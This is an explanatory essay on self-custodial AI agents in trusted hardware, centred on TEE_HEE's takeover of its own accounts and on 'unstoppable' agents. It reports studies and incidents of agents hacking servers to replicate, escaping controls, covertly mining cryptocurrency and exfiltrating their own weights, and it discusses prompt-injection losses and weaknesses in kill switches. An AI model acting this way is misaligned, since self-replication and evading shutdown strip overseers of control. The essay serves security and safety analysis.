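# Andrew Miller on the risks of unstoppable self-custodial AI agents

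## Who Andrew Miller is and how an AI agent can hold its own keys

A self-custodial AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, whose passwords and cryptographic keys sit in a protected part of a computer where no human can read or use them. It can hold money and run a social media account, but the people who set it up cannot spend the money or post in its name. Andrew Miller, a cryptography researcher, helped build one called TEE_HEE in October 2024. He and 24 others also wrote *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and cryptocurrency technology that warns of autonomous agents that nobody can shut down.

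Miller came to AI agents by way of Bitcoin. He told the podcast Zero Knowledge in 2024 that he was a graduate student in augmented reality when he went "totally down the rabbit hole" of Bitcoin and the older research on consensus. Consensus is the problem of getting many computers to agree on one record when some of them cheat. He then turned to privacy, working at the University of Maryland on Hawk, an early design for smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain that run as written and can hold and move funds) that could handle private data. He moved on to secure hardware later. His page at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign describes him as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and an associate director of the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities. By late 2024, when Into the Bytecode's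 *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research* came out, he was working on product at Teleport, which develops ways to lend out access to online accounts. The 2026 survey lists him under IC3, Teleport and Flashbots(X); Flashbots works on how Ethereum transactions get into blocks.

The AI developer Nous Research published the post describing TEE_HEE, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*. The post credits six creators by their online handles, including Miller's, socrates1024. The MEV Letter, a Flashbots newsletter, lists the same six. The post and the survey are both joint work, and neither shows who wrote which passage. The best source for Miller's own views is the Zero Knowledge interview, which he gave shortly before TEE_HEE went live.

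### Keys, enclaves and certificates

On Ethereum, a public blockchain, money belongs to an address, and every address has a private key, a long secret number. A payment goes through when it is signed with that key. Nobody can reset the key or override it, so whoever knows it controls the funds. An account on X has a password, and the company can restore access. A developer who wants to hand either one to a machine has the same problem, because people who have seen a secret cannot prove that they have forgotten it.

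A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that prevents others, even the machine's owner, from reading a program's data or changing its code. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and change every program it runs. On a rented cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among many customers, can do the same to the operating system. A TEE protects a program from both. Most phones contain one to guard the owner's face or fingerprint data, and as Allen and colleagues describe, recent server chips from Intel and AMD bring the same protection to cloud computing.

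Outsiders can't see inside the TEE, so they use remote attestation to check which code is running there. The hardware signs a certificate, called a quote, that identifies the code by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of a file changes. TEE_HEE used an Intel technology called TDX. The main contents of a TDX quote are a hash of the whole virtual machine and its start-up settings, a free field for the application to fill in, a record of whether the machine's firmware is up to date, and a chain of signatures that leads back to Intel. A sceptic can download the published source code, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the quote.

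### How TEE_HEE took over its own accounts

By 2024 a number of X accounts were posting text from language models. A popular one, @truth_terminal, needed a human operator to paste in the model's output or manage the login. Followers could not tell whether the operator interfered, because anyone with the password could write or delete posts, or alter the program, without leaving any sign that a person had done it. The creators of TEE_HEE call this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. The concern is that a human could be passing for an AI, the reverse of the usual worry about deepfakes.

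The technique behind TEE_HEE predates the agent. Miller described to Zero Knowledge a Teleport demonstration in which an enclave holds the right to post from someone's X account and lets a friend post exactly once. The enclave enforces this limit because X offers apps only a choice between reading and full read-and-write access. If the enclave also resets the password through "forgot password" and keeps the new password secret, the human owner loses the account altogether. TEE_HEE uses the same technique to give a language model, rather than a friend, access to the account.

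This took one step for the Ethereum wallet. The program generated a private key inside the enclave and never passed it to any outside service.

Giving the agent sole control of its X account was harder because the humans started out knowing the password. The takeover began with email, since anyone who controls the mailbox behind an X account can request a new password. The creators chose the email host Cock.li, which allows a mailbox with no recovery address, and gave the login to a program in the enclave that could operate a web browser. The program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options and changed its password to a new one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the mailbox it now controlled. It also deleted any phone number, disconnected all apps and ended every open session, because a phone number can be used to reset a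 password, a previously authorised app may still be able to post, and a logged-in browser needs no password. Finally, the program obtained an access token, a credential that lets software use X without a browser, and the agent began posting every 30 minutes.

The proof depends on the order of events. The enclave produced its quote immediately after the password reset, and the program wrote the name of the X account into the free field. The published code reaches that point only once the takeover is complete, so a valid quote containing the username is evidence that the takeover happened. The virtual machine had no administrator login or remote access, so the people running it could stop it but not look inside. The program was due to release the credentials after seven days.

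Checking all this takes some work. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, which the maker of the agent's underlying framework published after a stranger had launched a token in the agent's name, goes through the procedure. One register in the quote records what the machine loaded after starting. It begins as a string of zeros, and for each item the machine computes

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the item)

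where SHA-384 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. For TEE_HEE three hashes went in: one for the file system, one for the file that names the application, and one for a certificate. Anyone who runs the three through the formula in order should arrive at the value in the signed quote, and it is practically impossible to find different software that arrives there too. Still, the chain had loose ends in 2024. The file that names the application also contained secret access keys, so instead of publishing it Phala offered a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. And outsiders could not yet rebuild the base system bit for bit from its source code. They had to inspect the finished image, which is a good deal more laborious than the "download and compare" that the creators' post promises.

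### Exclusive ownership

The creators conclude from the experiment that "exclusive ownership" of its accounts gives an AI autonomy. They compare an agent's memory, model and control loop to a body, which others may inspect as long as nobody can tamper with it. Its accounts and wallets are its property, and these must also be kept secret because anyone who shares a password shares control. According to the Nous Research post, "True property is defined by what one can independently defend". The creators therefore consider an AI only a sophisticated puppet if it cannot prove that it alone holds its accounts.

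Autonomy in this narrow sense depends on who can use the keys, not on how well or how independently the agent thinks. TEE_HEE, a loop that posts twice an hour, qualifies, but a far more capable assistant does not if its owner keeps the password. Verifiable autonomy is a more exact name, because outsiders can check that no human can secretly steer the agent or use its accounts.

A public blockchain runs smart contracts without anyone's permission, but it cannot keep a secret. Validators, the computers that maintain the record, each have to re-run every contract, so everything a contract stores or computes is public. A contract can hold funds under fixed rules, but it cannot hold a password, so it cannot own an X account. The creators acknowledge that a private key would partly solve the problem, since an agent could sign each of its posts and readers could disregard the unsigned ones. But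 that key also has to be stored somewhere private.

They go further and argue that only TEEs will work. Miller gives much of the reasoning in his interview. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help, because whoever makes the proof has to know the secret. Fully homomorphic encryption computes on data while it stays encrypted, but somebody still holds the key that decrypts the result. The remaining candidate, secure multiparty computation, splits a secret among several computers that calculate together without any of them seeing the whole. Miller spent nearly three years on a system of this kind, when he still thought trusted hardware was "bad for users and bad for freedom". Poor performance discouraged him, but he changed his mind because the operators can collude by pooling their shares in private, and nobody can make them prove that they haven't.

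Even so, "only" is too strong. Allen and colleagues point out that commercial custody services already split keys this way, so that no single party has the whole key. An agent's wallet could do the same, for anyone willing to trust the people holding the shares not to collude. A TEE replaces that trust with trust in a chip maker. Miller's long-term ideal is to spread the shares over several machines, each running a TEE that stops its operator from colluding.

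### What an attestation leaves open

Allen and colleagues write the guarantee as Output = Program(Input). It establishes that the output came from this program and this input, not that the program is any good. If an agent in an enclave sent its money to a swindler, its attestation would remain valid, because the code would have run as published. A careful reader can at least study the source of ordinary software, but an agent's source is largely a loop around a language model, and nobody can tell from the loop what the model will write next. If the developer keeps the code private, outsiders can confirm that something ran unaltered, but not that it is safe. The survey suggests having a second language model, also in a TEE, inspect the private code and issue a score tied to the code's hash. It leaves to future research whether someone could write code that passes such an audit and still hides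 a back door.

TEE_HEE's model did not run in the enclave. The loop sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to language models, and the creators state openly that they trusted it to answer faithfully. The project's readme, copied at Ecosyste.ms, lists this among the current limitations. It is a large one, because the creators' own standard requires every component to be free of human interference. A person at OpenRouter, or at the company hosting the model, could have substituted a different answer. It would have gone out under the agent's name with the attestation intact, because the attestation covered who could use the account but not who chose the words. This gap is now easier to close. Nvidia released a confidential mode for its H100 AI chips in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none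 for one with 70 billion. Several providers now sell access to models running inside TEEs.

"Exclusive" also needs a qualification, because the developers are locked out of the accounts but the companies behind them are not. X can suspend or reassign an account, and whoever runs the mail server can presumably get into the mailbox. Only the Ethereum key is free of this kind of company control. The creators mention running an email server inside the TEE as an alternative, and they hope that platforms will one day move their own login systems into enclaves.

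The chip maker is another risk. Miller told Zero Knowledge that Intel could sign a false attestation for a "spy enclave" that protects nothing. He is somewhat reassured that, in a cloud, Intel designs the chip but a company such as Microsoft operates it, so a break would require both to misbehave. He adds that no firm would expose such a capability just to profit from trading data that stays sensitive for 20 seconds. That second argument applies poorly to a self-custodial agent, whose key must stay secret for as long as the wallet holds money.

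People who can physically reach the machine pose a more immediate problem. Two attacks researchers disclosed in September and October 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed that physical access and about $1,000 of equipment were enough to steal signing keys and forge attestations that passed the standard checks. TEE.fail worked against TDX, the technology under TEE_HEE, so Phala was wrong to write in October 2024 that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a TEE-based blockchain. No software update can repair the chips already sold. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a Flashbots forum post that thanks Miller for feedback, argues that TEEs were never promised to withstand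 physical access, that most people who deploy them use cloud data centres for this reason, and that better hardware is possible if somebody pays for it. Mahhouk and Miller (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, accept that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where, and propose tying it to evidence that the machine is in a trusted data centre. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* presents the *Proof of Cloud* design alongside an Intel scheme in which the operator vouches for its own machines. The Ritual engineer welcomes both approaches but concedes that a government could still secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate. One commenter asked whether the advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. For now it largely does, and an agent's key is out of human reach only to the extent that the people guarding the building keep everyone, including themselves, away from the machine.

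## What makes an agent unstoppable and what harm it could do

Allen and colleagues worry about unstoppable autonomous agents (UAAs), which they define as autonomous agents that nobody can shut down. A UAA may also have a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require them. Locking humans out of an agent's accounts does nothing to keep the agent running, because the people who guard a data centre can still switch off the machines in it.

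They see two ways an unstoppable agent could arise. Someone could deploy an agent specifically to persist on its own, possibly with malicious intent. Or an agent that provides an ordinary service could escape its sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in) and copy itself until it no longer depends on the people who launched it.

### Wallets and two meanings of autonomy

Allen and colleagues list among the field's misconceptions the idea that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. Companies that sell "agentic wallets" often claim this, since an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Part of the confusion arises because AI researchers and blockchain developers use the word "autonomous" differently. In AI, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers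 call a smart contract autonomous, even though it follows fixed rules, because it withstands tampering, censorship and shutdown. This second property is execution autonomy.

A wallet lets software pay and trade without a person approving each step, but it doesn't make a model smarter or harder to switch off. Ordinary finance can provide the same automation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), the American broker Robinhood reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents to trade in, with more than $100 million in them. Many of those accounts may be idle, and the broker can presumably close any of them.

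Execution autonomy combines several protections, and a TEE supplies only some of them, because the program inside it still runs on one machine that its owner can unplug. A blockchain is much harder to shut down. Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage because many computers keep the same record. But having every computer on a blockchain re-run a large language model would cost far too much, so an agent that is hard to stop would most likely rely on having many copies instead.

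### Four test cases

Truth Terminal, the popular X account whose operator handled the login, shows how little independence an agent with a fortune can have. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes its creator, Andy Ayrey, as approving the bot's posts and deciding whom it interacted with. Ayrey told followers that the bot wrote all its own tweets and that he controlled the wallet, as The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports. Both accounts can be true if the bot wrote the tweets and Ayrey approved them. When the investor Marc Andreessen offered the bot some bitcoin, the AI provided the address, according to IBM's article, but Blockworks reports that Ayrey made the address and posted it himself. Andreessen later conceded that paying Truth Terminal "is equivalent to sending the money to Andy". The bot had some intelligence autonomy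 but no execution autonomy, even after traders pushed the value of its tokens above a million dollars.

TEE_HEE held its own keys, but its operators could stop the machine at any time. That would have stopped the agent without giving anyone its keys, so TEE_HEE was self-custodial but stoppable.

An agent with no wallet or accounts is still a UAA if it breaks into other people's servers and installs copies of itself faster than people can find them. It doesn't need money or secret keys, so its creator may know every password it uses, and it doesn't have to prove its independence to anyone. Its limit is the supply of poorly defended machines powerful enough to run it.

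An agent that both replicates and holds its own keys would be harder to deal with, because anyone who seized one of its machines would not get its money. But the owner of a hacked server can read whatever is in its memory, including a private key, unless a TEE protects it. To protect its money, the agent would do better to rent machines with TEEs, but it would then have to pay a hosting company, which could cut it off.

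*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the parts for a self-sovereign agent already exist: wallets, cloud hosting, ways for an agent to earn money, and automatic updating. Some services that sell access to language models, including OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency. The agent can sustain itself only if its expected income covers its model queries, computing, storage and transaction fees, with a reserve for lean periods. The existence of these parts is weak evidence that an agent built from them would survive for long, and the paper calls self-sovereignty an "emerging possibility".

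The closest anyone has come to building an unstoppable agent is probably Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of Phala in which agents with their own tokens compete and reproduce. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can "give birth" to two others once its token reaches a total valuation of $500,000, and the token's holders vote on what the offspring will be like. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasises how little direct human intervention the agents need, thanks to blockchains and TEEs. But they still depend on human buyers and voters to reproduce, so they are far from escaping human control.

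### How the premises hold up

The argument that UAAs are coming has five premises: agents are becoming more capable, they are learning to replicate, training gives them goals that differ from the intended ones, most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and no party can intervene on decentralised infrastructure. Allen and colleagues published their survey in June 2026 and revised it in August, but much of its evidence is from 2025.

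They cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as evidence that agents are becoming more capable. METR had found that the length of the tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) has since enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at roughly four months. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for even the larger set to measure properly, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

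A 16-hour horizon means that an agent would probably succeed half the time at a task that takes a human expert 16 hours, not that it can keep itself running for 16 hours. METR's tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Keeping itself running on the open internet would be very messy work for an agent, which would have to deal with bills, identity checks and people trying to shut it down.

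The survey's account of replication was out of date when it appeared. Allen and colleagues write that copying onto external infrastructure "remains out of reach". They rely on two studies. In one, models copied themselves on a single machine. In the other, from 2025, models completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence, and identity verification was a particular obstacle. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, demonstrated the whole sequence in a laboratory. Their agents broke into a server, which avoids the identity check for renting one, then copied a complete language model and its supporting software onto the server and started the copy running.

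Success rates rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, not counting runs in which the models refused. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they copied somebody else's model. Models with openly published weights copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs. In one trial, such a model spread from Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next target, and no human intervened after the first prompt.

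Air and colleagues had made replication easy, though. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and was powerful enough to run the model. In the prompt, they told the agent to replicate and named the machine to attack. They did not test whether an agent could find suitable machines by itself, and they think finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Other assessments from 2026 are less alarming, largely because of what they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, in models that typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies they had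 on it disagreed. They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not probabilities. Although the review came out in October 2026, it covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the newest models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is more useful here because METR tested the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness to grow substantially within months. The report is less independent than an audit because the companies could redact material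 and could have withdrawn without anyone being told. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) links the incident to OpenAI's overhaul of its emergency procedures.

Allen and colleagues explain in two steps why an agent that can escape might try to. First, training rewards often fail to capture what developers intend, so an agent deployed for a harmless purpose can end up doing harm. Second, agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.

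There are scattered signs of such behaviour. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, though one such episode does not establish a stable drive to survive. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, and they concede that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

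These doubts apply only to the scenario in which a service agent escapes. Someone who wants an agent to persist can write that goal into its prompt, as Air and colleagues did. This deliberate route doesn't depend on misspecified rewards or instrumental convergence, and it is currently more plausible than an escape.

The remaining premise is that no party can intervene. On an ordinary platform, the operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. On a public blockchain, as Allen and colleagues point out, no one has that power, transactions are final, and an address may not be traceable to a person. This is largely true of the agent's money and contracts, but less so of the agent itself, because it has to run on physical machines. According to the survey's discussion of wallets, operators can shut down the models and infrastructure agents rely on. If an agent spread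 across many machines, each owner could stop one copy, but no single party could stop them all. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in experiments by Air and colleagues, who cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. "Unstoppable" is therefore a matter of degree, depending on how quickly defenders can find the copies and cooperate. This makes METR's question of how robust a deployment would be easier to answer than whether anyone could ever end it.

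Miller co-wrote the survey, but he has made no known statement of his own about agents beyond human control. The published outline of his Into the Bytecode interview, from December 2024, lists a segment of about seven minutes on "TEEs-based internet agents" and none on danger. The TEE_HEE post he co-wrote that autumn is cheerful, and Nous Research presented the agent as a social experiment, a pet rock released "into the digital wilderness". Because the survey and the post are both joint work, the differences between them don't show that Miller changed his mind.

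### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels write about a wider class of agents, most of which have an off switch. Juels also co-edited the survey with Giulia Fanti, so the two works are not independent warnings. Marino and Juels start from four properties of blockchains. No bank can freeze an account, no one can reverse a payment, addresses carry no names, and smart contracts pay out automatically, so the parties don't need to trust each other. From these properties they derive three new "vectors" of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They use "autonomy" in yet another sense, to mean that nobody can stop what the agent does on the blockchain.

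The running example is an agent whose operator tells it to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract is very hard to remove, and victims would struggle to learn that an agent wrote it, let alone which one. The agent could then use the proceeds to fund a second contract that offers a bounty for a crime. Because the contract guarantees payment, someone who would never trust an anonymous employer might accept.

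The most persuasive point here is that the contract stays on the blockchain after someone switches the agent off, and may go on collecting money from new victims. Even a stoppable agent can therefore cause some of the harm people associate with UAAs, by leaving behind a program that nobody can stop.

Marino and Juels go further, arguing that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability because money leads to so many others. An agent could buy stolen passwords, disinformation, or computing power to run copies of itself. Human criminals already buy all of these, and Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that agents would only be committing familiar blockchain crimes. They answer that agents operate at greater scale, make mistakes, and may pursue goals nobody gave them. The losses they report so far are blunders. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone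 $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another, AIxbt, lost $100,000 to an attacker who slipped it a command. Neither agent was out of control in the survey's sense.

The paper also lists reasons to think the danger is smaller. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check identities. Some contracts have built-in escape hatches, and Ethereum's record has been rolled back at least once. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. This power to freeze matters a good deal because, as Allen and colleagues observe, the new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, and the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. An agent that holds ether, as TEE_HEE did, is much safer from confiscation than one that keeps its savings in stablecoins.

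In the University of Bern's announcement of the survey, Juels compares joining crypto and AI naively to "soldering Jell-O", but predicts that the two could produce secure and reliable systems if combined well.

### How independent today's crypto agents are

A separate IC3 study suggests that most crypto agents are far less independent than this. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) searched more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects tagged as AI and found 1,035 that presented themselves as investment or trading agents. They then studied ten of these closely, choosing large projects of different types rather than a random sample. Three actively traded with pooled funds, two followed passive strategies such as earning interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

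Even for the four projects with public wallets, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had initiated the transactions. They also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, the two leading toolkits for building such agents. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Developers had launched over 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, but the Virtuals team said most were basic connections to outside services and few could execute trades at an advanced level.

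Early buyers took most of the money. Yu and colleagues traced 925,323 wallets holding the tokens of 11 agent projects and calculated a combined loss of $191.7 million, while the projects' own treasuries were $34.3 million ahead on paper. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains. The typical holder on every platform lost money or roughly broke even. This was a speculative bubble in tokens with AI branding, and it is a good reason to distrust any project that cites its token price as evidence of a capable agent.

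The study offers only limited reassurance about UAAs. Its trading data run mostly from October 2024 to November 2025, before the models that did well in the replication tests. Two of the researchers work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, and the third is affiliated with IC3 and Ava Labs, a blockchain company, though the findings are hardly favorable to the industry. More importantly, an agent could persist without beating the market, by living on a donation, freelance work or stolen computing power. The researchers also found no clear evidence of autonomous trading partly because a public wallet shows what was done with the money but not who decided to do it. They suggest that future agents use TEEs, among other tools, to prove that the declared program made its own trades, the kind of proof TEE_HEE's creators set out to provide.

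## Whether timelocks, kill switches and governance fit with verifiable autonomy

Someone who wants control over a self-custodial agent may want the power to halt it, recover its assets, limit what it may do, or change its code. Halting an agent doesn't recover its money, and a spending limit leaves it running with its keys in place. Changing the code is the broadest power, because a new version could shut the agent down, output its private key, or remove the limit. All four powers give humans some control over the agent, but it is difficult to keep that control while still letting outsiders check that no human is secretly directing it.

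### TEE_HEE's safeguards

TEE_HEE's creators could halt the agent and, after a delay, recover at least part of what it held. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials to its debug log so a human administrator could take back the X account or pass it to another AI. Because the agent ran on one machine, its creators could also "simply pull the power plug", according to the Nous Research post. They couldn't change the code while it ran, and they describe no limit on what the agent could post or spend.

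It is unclear whether the seven-day release included the Ethereum key. The creators write that the program will reveal "account credentials", but also that the private key never leaves the enclave. Taken literally, this means the administrator would get the passwords but never the ether. The project's readme, copied at Ecosyste.ms, mentions a "7-day recovery period for admin access" but doesn't specify what the administrator could access. If the key did stay inside, nobody could spend the ether once the machine shut down permanently, unless an encrypted copy of the key survived that another enclave could open.

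The safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the project's own standards. According to the readme, true autonomy requires a transfer of control that is "technically irreversible", but TEE_HEE's transfer reversed automatically after a week. The post discusses the single machine under safety, while the readme lists it as a limitation, a "single point of failure". Running the agent on many machines would fix that limitation but also remove the agent's off switch.

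### An agent with 100 ETH

Suppose an agent holds 100 ETH, may spend 2 ETH a day, and releases its key to its owner after seven days. These figures are inferred from the design, not taken from anything TEE_HEE did.

At worst, the agent spends 14 ETH before the owner gets the key and the remaining 86. If the owner unplugs the machine after three days, the agent has spent at most 6 ETH, but the other 94 may be stranded, because a program that isn't running can't release anything. An owner who cares only about the money should therefore leave a misbehaving agent running for another four days, at a cost of at most 8 ETH more. Unplugging makes sense if the agent is using the money to hurt other people, but the owner may lose 94 ETH by stopping it. Switching the machine back on after day seven might trigger the release, if the key survived on disk, but it would also restart the agent.

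Without the cap, the agent could lose all 100 ETH in its first transaction, leaving nothing for the timelock to return. TEE_HEE had roughly this setup, with a delay but no published cap.

### Does a safeguard spoil the proof?

A safeguard written into attested code arguably leaves the agent's autonomy verifiable within stated limits. Anyone who read TEE_HEE's source could learn about the seven-day release, and the attestation tied that source to the running program. For the first week, followers had good grounds to believe that no human could log in to the account. From the eighth day they had none, even though the original attestation was still valid. A claim of autonomy for one week is narrower than a claim that no human will ever touch the account, but outsiders can check it just as well. A fixed spending cap conflicts even less with verifiable autonomy, since it restricts the agent without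 letting any human use its accounts.

A safeguard is compatible with verifiable autonomy when a fixed rule determines when humans can step in, or when stepping in leaves a public record. A secret override destroys the proof of autonomy, because outsiders can't account for a copy of the password that a developer has secretly kept. A published override can be nearly as bad if people can use it whenever they like without leaving a trace. For example, if the code let an administrator fetch the password on request, followers who read the code would learn only that a human might have written any given post.

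One objection applies even to published timelocks. TEE_HEE's creators define property as what its owner can independently defend, and an agent that has to give up its password in a week has something closer to a lease. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who work with such agents, distinguishes autonomy, under which a higher power may still take over, from sovereignty, under which none can. By these definitions, TEE_HEE was autonomous but not sovereign. That description seems right, and the lack of sovereignty is a problem only for people who wanted it.

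The power plug is harder to defend, because the operator alone decides when to use it. An operator who can't write the agent's posts can still read them, and can switch the machine off if the posts become unwelcome. Restarts could be worse, because a language model's output usually varies from one run to the next. An operator able to restart the agent from an earlier saved state could do so repeatedly until it produced something they liked. There is no sign that TEE_HEE's creators did this, but an attestation of the code doesn't rule it out unless the code can detect that someone has restored an older copy of its stored data.

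Timelocks have a similar weakness. *Auditing a project*, a guide on Miller's website that coding agents can follow when they check software in a TEE, warns that the platform supplies no trusted clock. Each program has to get the time from somewhere, and the auditor has to assume that the operator of the machine is hostile. If a program relies on one time server, anyone who can fake that server's answer can persuade the program that the week is over. The guide uses a small timelock program as its example and lists what an auditor should try to break:

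- No request returns the secret before the release time.
- No single false clock can bring the release forward.
- Restoring an old copy of the stored data does not release a secret that the program had sealed.
- Repeating a request after the release reveals nothing further.

The TEE_HEE post doesn't explain how the agent told the time. A spending cap inside an enclave also needs care, because the program has to remember how much it has spent today. If the operator can restore yesterday's data, the agent can spend its allowance again. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* suggests a counter that only goes up, so the program can refuse to load out-of-date data, but developers have to build this into their own applications.

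*Evidence bundle*, another page on Miller's site, automatically matches the running code to a public repository, but somebody still has to read the code to judge whether a published safeguard works.

### Caps, circuit breakers and a Bitcoin wallet

The survey Miller co-wrote recommends automatic guardrails because an agent's reputation suffers only after it has done the damage. Some guardrails apply in advance, such as caps on spending and on the number of transactions in a given period. Others are circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

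If a smart contract holds the money and enforces the cap, the running total is on the blockchain, where nobody can reduce it. The cap also needs no human judgement, so it is the easiest safeguard to combine with verifiable autonomy. A circuit breaker is harder to combine because something has to reset it. If a person does that, they gain some control over the agent. An attacker who learns what trips the breaker could also use it to freeze an agent that has done nothing wrong.

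The survey leaves open which safety properties can be enforced this way. A contract can count ether and check whether a recipient is on an approved list, but it can't determine whether a payment to an unfamiliar address is for web hosting or for a crime. Although it can block a forbidden payment, it can't make the agent carry out a required one, such as repaying a loan, unless it controls the money for that purpose. A cap only slows losses. The invented agent could send a swindler 2 ETH a day without breaking its rule and would run out of money in 50 days.

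Many of these limits also assume that someone other than the agent owns the assets it controls. *ERC-8196*, an Ethereum standard from March 2026 (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), specifies a wallet for AI agents that carries out a transaction only with cryptographic proof that it complies with a policy set by the owner of the assets. This suits an assistant that spends its employer's money. A self-custodial agent has no such owner once the humans have withdrawn, so its creators would have to fix the policy at launch or leave somebody with the power to revise it.

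*TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution*, a proposal posted to a Bitcoin developers' forum in April 2026, combines limits with recovery. In this design, called PRECOP, the language model drafts payments but never has the key. A separate program in an enclave checks each draft against fixed rules and signs it only if it passes. A model that hallucinates or follows a malicious prompt can draft a forbidden payment but can't make one. But the Bitcoin network doesn't enforce these rules, so anyone who extracted the key from the enclave could ignore them.

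In case the enclave fails, the developers add a timelock. After 144 Bitcoin blocks, or about 24 hours, control passes to a group of human administrators, a set number of whom must sign together. The network enforces this delay, so the handover works even when the agent's machine is off, whereas TEE_HEE's release needed the machine to be running. With a comparable fallback, the owner in the invented example could switch off the machine after three days and collect the other 94 ETH about a day later.

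The handover is a limited check on a live agent. The developers use a relative timelock, for which Bitcoin counts the blocks since the coins last moved, so an agent that moves all its coins every day can keep the administrators out indefinitely, even while it misbehaves. The handover works better when the machine has died, because the coins stop moving and the administrators eventually gain access. It doesn't help against a thief who has the key, since the thief doesn't need to wait. The developers report several trials on a test network, including 1,000 random trades and repeated small reorganisations of the blockchain, but no trial of the handover itself.

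### Who may change the code

TEE_HEE ran on dstack, a framework for putting ordinary server software into TEEs. dstack began as a prototype of under 1,000 lines, described in the Flashbots forum post *Dstack*. In the replies, a member of the Phala team credits the idea to Miller. The prototype lets several machines share one key. To get the key, a new machine registers on a test blockchain and supplies an attestation, which an existing machine checks before sending a copy. A smart contract records the hash of the current application, and a script on each machine monitors the contract and loads the new version whenever the hash changes.

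Phala then built its own version, which TEE_HEE used, and has since developed the governance further. In the whitepaper's example, developers propose an update to an application by publishing the new code and submitting its hash to a smart contract. Designated people, who might include developers, security auditors and community representatives, sign their approval on the blockchain. Once enough have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list of approved versions. A separate key service, also running in TEEs, gives the application's secrets only to machines running an approved version. A developer can still load altered code onto a machine, but that code can't open the agent's data or wallet.

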